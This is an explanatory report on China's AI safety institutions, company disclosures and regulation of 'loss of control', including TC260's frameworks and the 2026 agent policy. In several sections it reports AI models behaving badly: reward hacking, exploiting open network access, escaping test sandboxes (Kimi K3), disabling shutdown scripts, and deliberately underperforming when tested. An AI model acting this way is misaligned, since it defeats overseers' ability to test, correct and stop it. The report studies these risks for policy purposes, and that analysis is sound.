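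Britain's AISI has staff, a budget and an official task of testing advanced models. China divides comparable work among several bodies.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 around the Paris AI summit, is the body that presents itself abroad as the Chinese counterpart. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", and "network" is the more accurate word. According to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*, it has no budget or staff of its own and draws on people employed at Tsinghua, BAAI, CAICT and elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment describes it as a body that represents China in international discussions and brings Chinese experts together. It was not set up to test models. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported that it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the 2025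 World Artificial Intelligence Conference.

CAICT, the think tank under MIIT, comes closer to being a tester. It opened registration for a new round of safety evaluations in 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Most of its published results for 2025 did not name the models, which may make companies more willing to take part but prevents users from comparing products. CAICT also has influence through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which it leads and which most large developers belong to. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes that position as a likely source of considerable power over the industry.

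Shanghai AI Laboratory does much of the technical work, though safety is not its main mission. IAPS credits it with OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models, and with the safety benchmark SALAD-Bench. Such tests need regular maintenance, but ChinAI's *Abandoned?* found in 2025 that the page and rankings for Flames, a safety benchmark on OpenCompass, had not changed since December 2023.

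The laboratory has a more direct route to the regulator through Zhou, who chairs TC260's working group on AI safety standards. ChinaTalk calls the group arguably the most consequential AI safety body in China. If the group adopted some version of the red and yellow lines, companies would have a much stronger reason to observe them.

Zeng Yi leads two smaller bodies in Beijing. He is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and directs the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. Superalignment means aligning systems that are more capable than the people supervising them. Zeng's proposal on this subject is mutual alignment between people and AI. The institute's English abbreviation, Beijing-AISI, resembles that of the British institute, but the Beijing institute is a city institution without a national mandate.

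Under this arrangement, China has several sources of expertise, but nobody is clearly in charge of deciding whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release. A foreign government that wants to compare test results has to hold discussions with CnAISDA and go to CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory for the tests.

### The size of the field

Concordia AI keeps a database of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety. In July 2026 it published a new edition of its *State of AI Safety in China* report, with a companion website. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the database shows output rising from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 by mid-2026. The report's 2024 edition counted nearly 15 a month over the preceding half-year, many of them from 11 research groups. Labenz estimated that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred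 papers a month, so China's output could be similar or several times smaller.

By ChinaTalk's count, Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for about one in ten of the papers in the database, which would be five or six a month at the present rate. Most of the others come from universities, because China has few independent safety organisations of the kind that started the field in the United States. In July 2026 Tsinghua's College of AI opened a safety hub whose speakers cited research centres in London and Berkeley as models.

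Concordia counts only papers that it classes as frontier safety, though its figures are often taken as a measure of all Chinese safety research. The figures do not show what share of the wider field, which includes much work on content, privacy and ordinary software security, concerns the most dangerous systems. Each paper also counts equally, whether it presents a minor benchmark or a major discovery. Topics within the frontier category closely follow Western ones, such as deception, interpretability and models' awareness of being tested.

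Some newer work addresses how to publish a model's weights without its most dangerous abilities, a problem that matters especially in China. At an event during the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Labenz saw a presentation on "mixture of experts" models, which send each question to a few of their many specialised parts. The presenters proposed confining hazardous knowledge to particular parts, which a developer could switch off or remove. They had not published a paper, so nobody outside the team can yet check how well this works or whether further training would restore the removed knowledge.

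### What companies promise and publish

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that these closely resemble the promises developers made at the Seoul AI summit earlier that year. In July 2025 CnAISDA presented a version with a little more on frontier risks and international cooperation, but DeepSeek did not sign it.

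The Seoul promises included publishing a framework for handling severe risks. Labenz found that the Chinese signatories had never done so, which he called a real failure. He suspected that companies and officials both see setting standards as the government's job, and that a company might seem to overstep by publishing its own. If he is right, the missing frameworks do not imply that the companies do no testing, but without them outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

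The research company SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 to measure how much the developers disclose about safety testing. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reported that only 31 of the models (3.6%) had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by the day of launch. This percentage probably understates disclosure for important models, because an average of about 95 releases per company must include many minor variants. SemiAnalysis also gave no equivalent figure for American companies. Neither problem affects its finding that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together.

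Outside ratings of the Chinese companies are low. The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts, including Zeng, to grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence collected up to 3 June. The table compares the Chinese companies with Anthropic, which had the highest overall grade. Zhipu is listed as Z.ai.

| Subject | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
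| Overall | D- | D- | F | C+ |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |

Z.ai and DeepSeek had received a D in the previous edition, in late 2025, while Alibaba's grade stayed the same. The reviewers criticised all three for having no published safety framework and no clear channel for whistleblowers. They described leaving existential risk entirely to the government as "complete passivity". They credited Z.ai with being more open than its Chinese peers, and Alibaba with disclosing more about its models' tendency to misbehave.

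The Chinese companies got their best grades on current harms, the subject closest to what Chinese regulators already test. Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher there than Meta (D-) and Elon Musk's xAI (F). Low grades are not limited to Chinese companies, since xAI and the French company Mistral also failed overall. Labenz similarly argues that much of the American lead in safeguards comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the other American companies are much closer to the Chinese ones.

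The grades measure disclosure as well as conduct. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers relied mainly on public material and a survey, which Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer. A company that tested thoroughly in private would still get a poor grade. Axios adds that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, so it may set a stricter standard than others would. Still, direct tests support part of the verdict. The Decoder reported that when the British and American institutes examined Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks.

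Companies reveal some problems in their technical papers. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, found accounts of agents that used network access left open in their test environments, and of some that crashed internal systems. A common cause was reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing the task as intended. Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in June 2026 that this inevitably results from training hard towards an imperfect measure. None of the papers Colville read described an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment. In August 2026 the American company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment developed by Britain's AISI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*.

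Some companies have begun to do more safety work. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in October that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department, and it described DeepSeek's efforts to limit reward hacking. Zhipu published a list of the software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found but later took it down. The company now says on its website that future findings will appear in state vulnerability databases.

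## How the state defines and regulates loss of control

Chinese officials now describe loss of control in some detail. In 2024 they wrote about a hypothetical future machine, and by 2026 they were citing failures that developers had already seen in tests. But the fullest descriptions are in guidance that companies may legally ignore. Regulators wrote most of the binding rules to address other dangers, and the main check on a new model comes only when a company offers it to the public.

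### Two senses of the term

The Chinese word 失控 ("loss of control") covers events of very different sizes. Tsinghua CISS distinguishes two dimensions in its glossary: a person or machine may stop following set rules or people's wishes, or people may lose the ability to operate and manage it. The first can happen without the second. Lawyers on the legal site Mondaq give the example of a customer-service agent that should only look up orders but issues refunds because its permissions are too wide. Its behaviour is out of control, but an engineer can still switch it off.

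A system that competes with people for power would be much more dangerous than the refund agent. It might gather computing resources, copy itself and resist any attempt to stop it. A model that prevents its own shutdown to finish an ordinary task falls between the two. The refund agent is a minor problem because people can shut it down, but this model has disabled that remedy, even though it may not be seeking power.

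### Three versions of the framework

TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) reported that the framework divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those arising from its use. One risk was that AI might become autonomous and attempt "to seize control from humans". *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard, said the drafters could not rule out that future AI would obtain outside resources by itself, replicate, become self-aware and seek power.

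The second version, dated 15 September 2025, added to the scenario that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power. This matters because a leap might not give overseers the warning that a gradual rise in ability would. TC260 also added a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

Other changes in 2025 made the framework more practical. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, noted a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them by where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the new version a "major leap" in governance logic, according to China Daily, because its main aim was now to keep the technology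 under human control. His praise is not quite independent, since the laboratory's director chairs TC260's working group on AI safety standards.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September 2026. According to its preface, AI now shows signs of accelerating its own progress through "recursive self-improvement" (自我递归提升), and whether this will outrun human foresight and control "needs attention and vigilance" (需要予以关注和警惕).

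The section on defects in models lists more concrete risks. To complete a task, a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive its examiners, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. A box gives cases from industry reports. Some models rewrote or disabled the script meant to shut them down. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done. Models trying to raise their test scores also broke out of their isolated environments and into real systems.

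The 2024 scenario about the future included acquiring outside resources. Two years later, TC260 lists the same behaviour as a present defect, along with false answers and weak resistance to attack. It does not name the models or estimate how often they do this, so the box is better evidence of what Chinese regulators take seriously than of how common the problem is.

The new version also separates the two senses of loss of control more clearly. It lists agents misusing their permissions as a risk of application, and AI escaping human control as a "secondary" risk, the category for effects on society. The principle on loss of control still combines the two, beginning with preventing agents from behaving uncontrollably and ending with keeping AI under human control at all times.

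Wen Yuheng, a specialist in AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, explained the emphasis on agents in a state television interview, published in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He said people used to project activities from the physical world into cyberspace, but now an agent's actions in cyberspace can spill over into the physical world. He called this a structural change for governance.

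Safety is still not the overriding aim. The third version calls for studying shared principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, but the same paragraph describes promoting innovation and development as the first priority (第一要务).

### How much force the framework has

The framework is not binding. Wen acknowledged this in his interview, but said that regulators could measure companies against it. A company that ignored the framework might therefore do badly in an inspection.

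Li Yangchun works at the China Academy of Cyberspace Research, which helped to write the third version. He told state television that the version's assessment system combined companies' own checks, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre that also took part in the drafting, said that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. If testers do not yet check for these weaknesses routinely, they are unlikely to be ready for a model that conceals its abilities.

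An appendix on agents comes closest to a set of instructions. As OhmyNews describes it, a company should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve high-risk operations. When retiring an agent, the company should withdraw its credentials and stop any processes still running. OhmyNews compares this to managing staff from hiring to departure.

These precautions suit the agent that issues refunds. They would also hinder a system seeking power, because it would start with little access. But they depend on the barriers holding, and the framework's box describes models that found flaws in their environment and got past such barriers.

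CAICT, the research academy under MIIT, ranked risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. It put severe risks that are likely and already visible in current systems first. It gave "medium-low priority" to self-aware AGI and loss of control because it thought them unlikely soon, though extremely serious, and it still recommended long-term monitoring.

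That is a reasonable way to divide a limited inspection budget. It works less well for deciding when to prepare, because a government cannot develop tests and train inspectors after a sudden leap in AI's abilities. The 2025 framework's scenario is therefore a reason to start preparing while the risk still looks remote.

### Xi's statement and the Qiushi article

Xi Jinping said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), and asked for close attention to its intrinsic and derivative risks. MIRI, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, quotes him as calling on people to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency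 response.

China's ethical norms of 2021 already contained the phrase about human control, but it mattered more coming from Xi. Two months after his speech, the third version of the framework listed his four measures in the same order, followed by the same points about security and abuse, and ended with the phrase about keeping AI always under human control. Xi's speech created no duty for any company, but it evidently shaped the guidance that regulators use.

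In November 2026 Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal, carried an article on an "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI could improve itself at an accelerating pace until it far surpassed people. Observers dispute how much authority the article has. The journal's editors are unlikely to print an idea that the leadership considers out of bounds, so the article suggests that officials can discuss the possibility openly. It does not show that the leadership expects an intelligence explosion or has decided how to respond to one. The subject was not entirely new, because TC260 had already warned about recursive self-improvement in September.

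### The policy on AI agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued a policy on the orderly use and innovative development of AI agents (智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见). It lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and software flaws. Developers must improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Users should know about the decisions an agent makes by itself and keep the final say.

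The four abilities correspond to stages of a failure. If an agent that maintains a company's database began to delete customer records, monitoring software would have to detect the deletions, an engineer would need a way to interrupt the agent, the system would have to block further commands, and the company would need a copy of the lost records. Most of these are ordinary engineering tasks, but they become much harder if the agent hides the deletions or disables the controls.

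The word "operational" suggests the narrower sense of loss of control, in which an agent makes mistakes while doing its job. The policy could still help with the larger danger of a system seeking power, since companies would need to detect and block that behavior too. But an agent's mistakes are easier to discover than its intentions, and Reuters reports no requirement to look for hidden goals.

The lawyers on Mondaq class the document as policy rather than regulation, though they see it as a guide to where regulation is going. News reports make it sound like a regulation by saying that it "requires" these measures. Companies are more exposed to existing law. If an agent misused a tool because its permissions were too broad, a court or regulator might find that the company had failed in its duty to protect security. The lawyers say the possible results include damages, claims for breach of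 contract and penalties for data violations. Most of this liability arises after the harm, though the prospect of it may persuade companies to take precautions.

A mandatory national standard on agent safety would have more force, and China has begun drafting one. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the world's first. Its effect on loss of control will depend largely on whether it includes tests for deception and resistance to shutdown, or only for permissions and record-keeping.

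On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape a sandbox (an isolated test environment), circumvent safety limits and attack real systems outside. This can happen before a model has any customers.

### The Cybersecurity Law and emergency planning

The Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature passed in 2016 and amended in October 2025, ranks above all of these documents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amendment added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks and on security oversight. The amendment also endorses using AI to protect networks. It gives regulators a legal basis for supervising AI risks, but its language is general and does not specify which abilities are too dangerous or when a developer should stop training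 a model.

China's emergency planning system offers another way to deal with loss of control. In February 2025 the government released a new National Emergency Response Plan, which lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as a matter for "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, which they define as events that cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage.

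The plan is weaker evidence than that, because the list also includes network data security, and most data breaches cause no deaths. An entry on such a list shows that officials want to hear about AI incidents early, but not which incidents they have in mind. Together with the scenarios in TC260's framework, however, the entry makes Zhang and colleagues' conclusion plausible.

China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases:

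- prevention and preparedness
- monitoring and early warning
- response and rescue
- recovery and reconstruction

TC260 applied these phases to generative AI in guidelines issued in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents, including AI-generated cyberattacks, model tampering and backdoors, into ten categories and four levels of severity. They also recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. This monitoring would probably catch a chatbot that started producing malicious code, but it might miss an agent that copied itself elsewhere while its messages looked normal.

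The 15th Five-Year Plan takes a similar approach but adds little detail. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, national planners want risk management over the whole life of an AI system, stronger security assessments, and arrangements for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The only risks they name are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. They do not mention loss of control, though a five-year plan can reasonably leave details to later rules.

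Individual officials went further at the meetings where the legislature adopted the plan. The head of MIIT said that AI must remain under people's control. Miao Wei, a former MIIT head, proposed an emergency system shared by several departments, with regular drills. Drills would be useful because an agent that escaped control in a power company's network could involve the CAC, MIIT and the police at once.

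The table sets out how far each instrument deals with the two senses of loss of control.

| Instrument | Force | Agent that exceeds its permissions | System that competes for power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 3.0 (2026) | Advice | Detailed guidance | Warns of AI escaping human control |
| Agent policy (May 2026) | Government policy document | Main concern | Indirect help, through detection and blocking |
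| Agent-safety standard | Compulsory once adopted | Likely main concern | Not yet known |
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Binding | Not among the main criteria | Not among the main criteria |
| Cybersecurity Law (amended 2025) | Binding | General oversight of AI risks | General oversight of AI risks |
| National emergency plan (2025) | Directs official planning | AI security incidents in general | AI security incidents in general |
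| 15th Five-Year Plan (2026) | Steers later policy | General risk management | General risk management |

### A stronger model that stays inside the company

Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model much more capable than any it sells and decides not to release it for six months. Meanwhile, the developer runs hundreds of copies as agents that write code, design experiments and help train a successor.

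The generative AI measures of 2023 cover services to the public, so they would not apply until the developer offers the model to outside users. Under the measures, a provider whose model could influence public opinion or mobilise society must register it and pass a security assessment, with accompanying content tests, before launch. The assessment covers political content, discrimination, fair dealing, individual rights, transparency and reliability.

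Ethics review might apply earlier, since it covers research in sensitive areas. But the company's own committee would usually make the first decision, and recursive self-improvement is not on the national list of projects that need a second review by outside experts.

The agent policy is relevant because the developer is running agents, and the lawyers on Mondaq advise companies to control the agents they use internally as well as those they sell. The developer should therefore be able to detect and block bad behaviour, but the reported requirements do not oblige it to prove this to anyone before starting work. If an agent broke into another company's network, the developer could face liability under existing law, but only after the break-in.

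Voluntary promises fill part of the gap. The third version of the framework contains guidance on research and development, and asks companies to build in safety from a product's design to its retirement. The companies that signed the December 2024 commitments promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them throughout their life cycle. A developer that kept these promises would test the internal model, but could withhold the results. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive hacking without publishing the results.

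The developer would therefore face several general duties and expectations before release, but none of these instruments would require it to tell the regulator how capable the model was, or to get official permission before letting the model work on its successor. This is a serious gap, because the escapes that worry the CAC have happened in test environments, and a check just before release would come too late to prevent them.

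There are good reasons to regulate most models only once they are released. Regulators can see a public service much more easily than a research project, and a model with millions of users can do harm that a laboratory experiment can't. Requiring a licence for every experiment would also slow ordinary research. These reasons are weaker for a model that writes software, has access to powerful computers and is helping to build its own replacement.

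The state would have considerable power over the model once the developer wanted to launch it. In 2023, Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules. The state loses some of this power if the developer publishes the weights. TC260 points out in the third version that other people can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy.

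China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which the American company Anthropic has advocated. Its standards let developers commission safety assessments from third parties. These could cover internal models, but a developer worried about the results might not commission one.

### A proposal for frontier safety policies

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, want Chinese regulators to fill this gap by requiring developers of frontier models to adopt frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a developer commits in advance to particular safeguards if a model reaches particular dangerous abilities. They also recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks.

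They accept that China already has rules for assessment before launch and for reporting incidents. But they object that these rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophe during research and development remains weak. They compare their proposal to a building code that prevents fires, and much of emergency response to a fire escape.

A policy of this kind would specify, before training begins, which abilities the developer will test for and how often, what result counts as crossing a threshold, and what must happen then. For example, a company might decide that if a model can copy itself to an outside computer without help, engineers must cut its network access and strengthen the protection of its weights before continuing. This decision would be easier to make in advance than after the company had spent heavily on the model and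 heard that a rival was about to release its own.

The proposal fits into China's existing emergency system. Writing the policy belongs to the first phase, prevention and preparedness, and testing models at set intervals belongs to the second, monitoring and early warning. Regulators would not need a new theory of AI or a new ministry. They also have experience setting numerical pass marks, since the national standard on generative AI contains many.

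Zhang and colleagues also point to similar rules abroad. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer sets up a safety framework before putting a model on the market and defines at least one level of capability that no current model has reached. The code also provides for lighter tests at chosen points, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power. A test linked to computing power could cover the internal model in the example above, since it would not depend on a launch date. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks.

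If Labenz is right that Chinese companies leave standards to the government, they would keep making promises without frameworks under a voluntary scheme, but a clear instruction from the CAC might change their behaviour quickly.

Still, thresholds work only if the tests are reliable. The third version of TC260's framework mentions models that recognised a test and deliberately did badly, and such a model could stay below every threshold. Outside examiners could make it harder for a company to cheat, but they would have as much difficulty as the company in testing such a model. Regulators would need tests that a model cannot easily recognise, or ways of examining its internal workings, and researchers are still developing both.

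The level of the thresholds would also be controversial. A company might set its own just above what its next model could do, while the government would need staff who understood frontier models well enough to revise the thresholds every few months. Zhang and colleagues' definition of catastrophe makes agreement somewhat easier. It covers dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, far short of extinction, so an official could support the policy without believing that AI will ever compete with people for power.

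Such thresholds could go in the mandatory standard on agent safety, though it might apply only to agents on the market. To cover the internal model, its drafters would have to extend it to agents that a company runs for its own research.

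## How national strategy and academic priorities shape the debate

Zhang and colleagues would have to persuade Chinese officials before their frontier safety policies could bind any company. Scholars and engineers have more influence on China's AI rules than outsiders often assume, but mainly on problems the leadership has already decided to address. The state also influences these scholars and engineers through funding and its choice of advisers.

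### From public complaint to regulation

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes Chinese AI policymaking as a funnel. The process starts with a change in the world, such as the release of ChatGPT. Party ideology and Xi Jinping's priorities then determine whether officials see the change as a problem, and what kind of problem. Academics, journalists, think tanks and companies argue about solutions in what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas", and ministries compete to turn some of these into rules. In practice, a proposal may go back and forth several times. Writing in 2023, Sheehan saw no sign that Xi was managing the details of AI regulation, as he had with some other policies.

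*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes how China's first rules on recommendation algorithms came about. Officials were worried that news apps had replaced the Party in choosing which stories people saw. Then in 2020, a magazine article drawing on research by Chinese sociologists showed how delivery apps endangered riders through the routes and deadlines they set. The article caused a public outcry, and within a year regulators had added protections for workers whose schedules depend on algorithms.

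Experts also changed the rules on generative AI. The CAC's draft of April 2023 would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which is practically impossible with text from millions of websites. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that scholars held roundtables and published specific amendments, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version, in July, included many of the scholars' suggestions. The NDRC, the economic planner, signed it second after the CAC, and signature order matters in China because it affects ministries' budgets and officials' careers.

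In both cases, the experts argued for policies that suited the leadership. The protections for riders came during a crackdown on large technology companies, and the softer rules of 2023 came when the economy was weak and China had fallen behind in AI. Neither case shows that scholars could persuade the government to restrain an industry that the government was trying to grow.

Some experts have a formal role. Xue Lan chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, and the CAC often brings in scholars from think tanks attached to other ministries when it drafts rules. Specialists can also influence the rules through technical standards. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) notes that Chinese regulators often leave the details to standards, which companies and researchers help to write. A scientist who can offer Zhou Bowen's working group at TC260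 a usable test for deception may therefore achieve more than one who gives a general warning.

Delegates to the annual political meetings have a public platform but less influence, as the fate of their 2023 call for an AGI "moonshot" suggests.

### Development and security

Chinese leaders habitually pair "development" with "security" (anquan), and people who want to influence policy usually argue in those terms. Zhang Linghan, a prominent legal scholar, titled an analysis of the 2023 rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security" (Singer and Sheehan's translation). The phrase is common in Party circles, and it lets advocates of lighter regulation argue on security grounds.

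Scholars can use the same pairing to argue for stricter rules, for example by saying that a serious accident would set the industry back. It is much less useful to someone who wants to stop AGI research, because stopping it means rejecting development in at least one field. Even so, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin signed a call to prohibit superintelligence for the time being.

The Carnegie Endowment found that debate about AI was unusually open in 2023 because the questions were technical and ministries had not yet built up interests to defend. Even so, few participants would argue against Party ideology, and officials would not consider a proposal that contradicted Xi's stated wishes.

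Political attention to the field has increased since then. In July 2025, Singer and Sheehan reported that provincial authorities were screening DeepSeek's potential investors, that some of its staff had reportedly surrendered their passports, and that leading AI researchers had been told to avoid travelling to the United States. Singer and Sheehan suggested that companies might now hesitate to adopt frontier safety policies that differed from what the Party seemed to expect.

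Some influential members of China's AI policy community privately express growing worry about frontier risks, according to *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026). The official reaction to American warnings that autumn was much harsher.

### The April 2025 study session

At a Politburo study session, an outside expert lectures China's most senior officials on a single subject. Xi's Politburo holds one roughly every six weeks. ChinaTalk describes a two-hour meeting, mostly lecture, that Party staff prepare carefully. One lecturer in 2013 spent more than three months on his session, and there can be three dress rehearsals. The sessions mainly settle and publicise the leader's view of a subject, so the lecturer has little room to say anything unexpected.

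The session of 25 April 2025 was the Politburo's second on AI. Gao Wen, later a co-author of the 2021 paper on the dangers of AGI, had lectured at the first, in October 2018. The second lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University who specialises in computer vision and pattern recognition. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of expert comments, Helen Toner of CSET took the choice of an "old-school" researcher as a sign that the Politburo had no special interest in language models or AGI. ChinaTalk was more hopeful because both lecturers had spoken publicly about risks. Zheng had called AI a double-edged sword and said that technology had sometimes caused disasters for humanity.

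The official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), mostly covers Xi's remarks and omits the content of Zheng's lecture. Most of the remarks concern opportunity. Xi called AI a strategic technology that was transforming industry and daily life. He wanted breakthroughs in basic theory, Chinese control over advanced chips and basic software, and wider use of AI in scientific research. He thought China's advantages were its data, industrial system and market size. The state was to help through tax policy, government purchasing and AI teaching at every stage of education.

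In one paragraph on risk, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities but also "unprecedented risks and challenges". He asked for faster work on laws and ethical standards, and for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. He did not name a particular technology or describe what might go wrong.

Contributors to DigiChina's collection disagreed about how much the speech mattered. Scott Singer thought it signalled that regulation was imminent. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, both connected with Concordia AI, pointed out that China's leadership had never called AI risks unprecedented before. But they doubted that the speech would speed up the rules, because the standards bodies already had detailed work plans.

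### Where the wording came from and where it went

The table shows that officials and scientists were discussing early warning and emergency response before Xi took up the subject. It draws on DigiChina, ChinaTalk, and Zhang and colleagues for the events around the session.

| Date | Source | Relevant content |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | National AI ethics norms | Mechanisms similar to those Xi later named |
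| September 2024 | Statement by Chinese and foreign experts, including Yao and Xue | Institutions for AI "emergency preparedness" |
| December 2024 | TC260 draft guide | Emergency response for generative AI |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA document at the Paris summit | Early-warning thresholds for catastrophic or existential risks |
| February 2025 | National emergency plan | Monitoring and prevention of AI security incidents |
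| **April 2025** | **Xi at the study session** | **Technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response** |
| Later in 2025 | State Council white paper on national security | "Agile governance", tiered management and rapid response |
| September 2025 | TC260 guide, final version | Emergency response for generative AI |
| October 2025 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | Monitoring and assessment of AI risks |
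| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response |

The session probably influenced the five-year plan most, since the plan's wording is very close to Xi's. It cannot have had much to do with the existence of TC260's guide, because the committee had published a draft four months earlier. Wagner and Zhou were therefore largely right about the standards. Xi gave an existing idea the highest political backing. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* described provincial leaders scrambling to show that they shared his priorities.

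Xi's phrases can remain in official use for years. At the 2018 session, according to the Jamestown Foundation, he urged scientists to venture into AI's "no man's land". The State Council used the same expression in its AI Plus document seven years later.

CnAISDA's document had originally linked early warning to catastrophic and existential risks, but Xi mentioned no specific danger, and the five-year plan names only more ordinary ones. The scientists who worry about catastrophe got the early-warning mechanism they wanted, but no commitment to use it against catastrophic risks.

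Xue was the lead author of a report that called AI safety a "global public good", meaning that every country benefits when one reduces a shared danger. Xi told the Politburo that AI could be an "international public good". Singer took this as a sign that Chinese leaders were listening to the international safety debate. But ChinaTalk noted that Xi was talking about the benefits of AI itself, in a passage on helping developing countries acquire it. That reading is more natural, and it makes the phrase an argument for spreading Chinese AI.

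### Agile governance

The term "agile governance" in the white paper is closely associated with Xue, who helped to develop the concept in China. He explained it to the podcast host Kaiser Kuo in the summer of 2026. In Kuo's *Agile Governance*, Xue says that regulators normally gather all the evidence, consult everyone affected and try to leave no gaps, but that AI will have changed by the time they finish. He therefore wants them to act quickly and accept that their rules will be incomplete. He also wants regulators and companies to stop treating each other as enemies. The approach also includes light-touch tools.

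Xue, Jia and Zhao (2024), in *Agile Governance Practices in Artificial Intelligence*, propose sorting AI applications into classes by their risks and the characteristics of the industry, and giving each class its own set of policy tools. The regulator would first identify an application's class and then choose a combination of tools from that class's set. Xue and colleagues think this would help because government departments, with their fixed hierarchies and procedures, cope badly with uncertainty.

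Song Hualin, a law professor at Nankai University, gives examples of such matching in *论风险分级分类规制的法治化*, an article on the law of risk-based regulation in general. He describes risk as, in a sense, a product:

risk = total damage × probability of the damage in a given period

Regulators could ban a high-risk activity or require a licence for it. For a low-risk activity, they could ask a company only to register or disclose information, and for even lower risks they could rely first on self-regulation. Song warns that the indicators may be poor and that regulators may neglect activities they have rated low-risk.

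Both warnings apply to loss of control. The possible damage is enormous, but nobody has a reliable figure for its probability, so the expected damage could be large or small depending on who estimates it. CAICT and Xue, for example, rank the danger very differently.

Zhang Linghan writes in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026) that Chinese regulators have stepped in when AI applications began to cause tangible social concern. Waiting for such concern is sensible with deepfakes or unfair delivery schedules, because a regulator can correct the problem after the first complaints, but it would be a poor way to deal with a system that people could no longer switch off.

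Chinese regulation is also stricter in practice than the theory suggests. *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径*, by Liu Xiaoxiao and Yang Guoliang, analysed policy texts from 2017 to 2024. It found that binding rules dominated, with too few softer measures, and that policy concentrated on the early stages of governance and neglected the later ones. Regulators may be slow to notice new kinds of problem, but once they do, they tend to impose compulsory checks early in the process.

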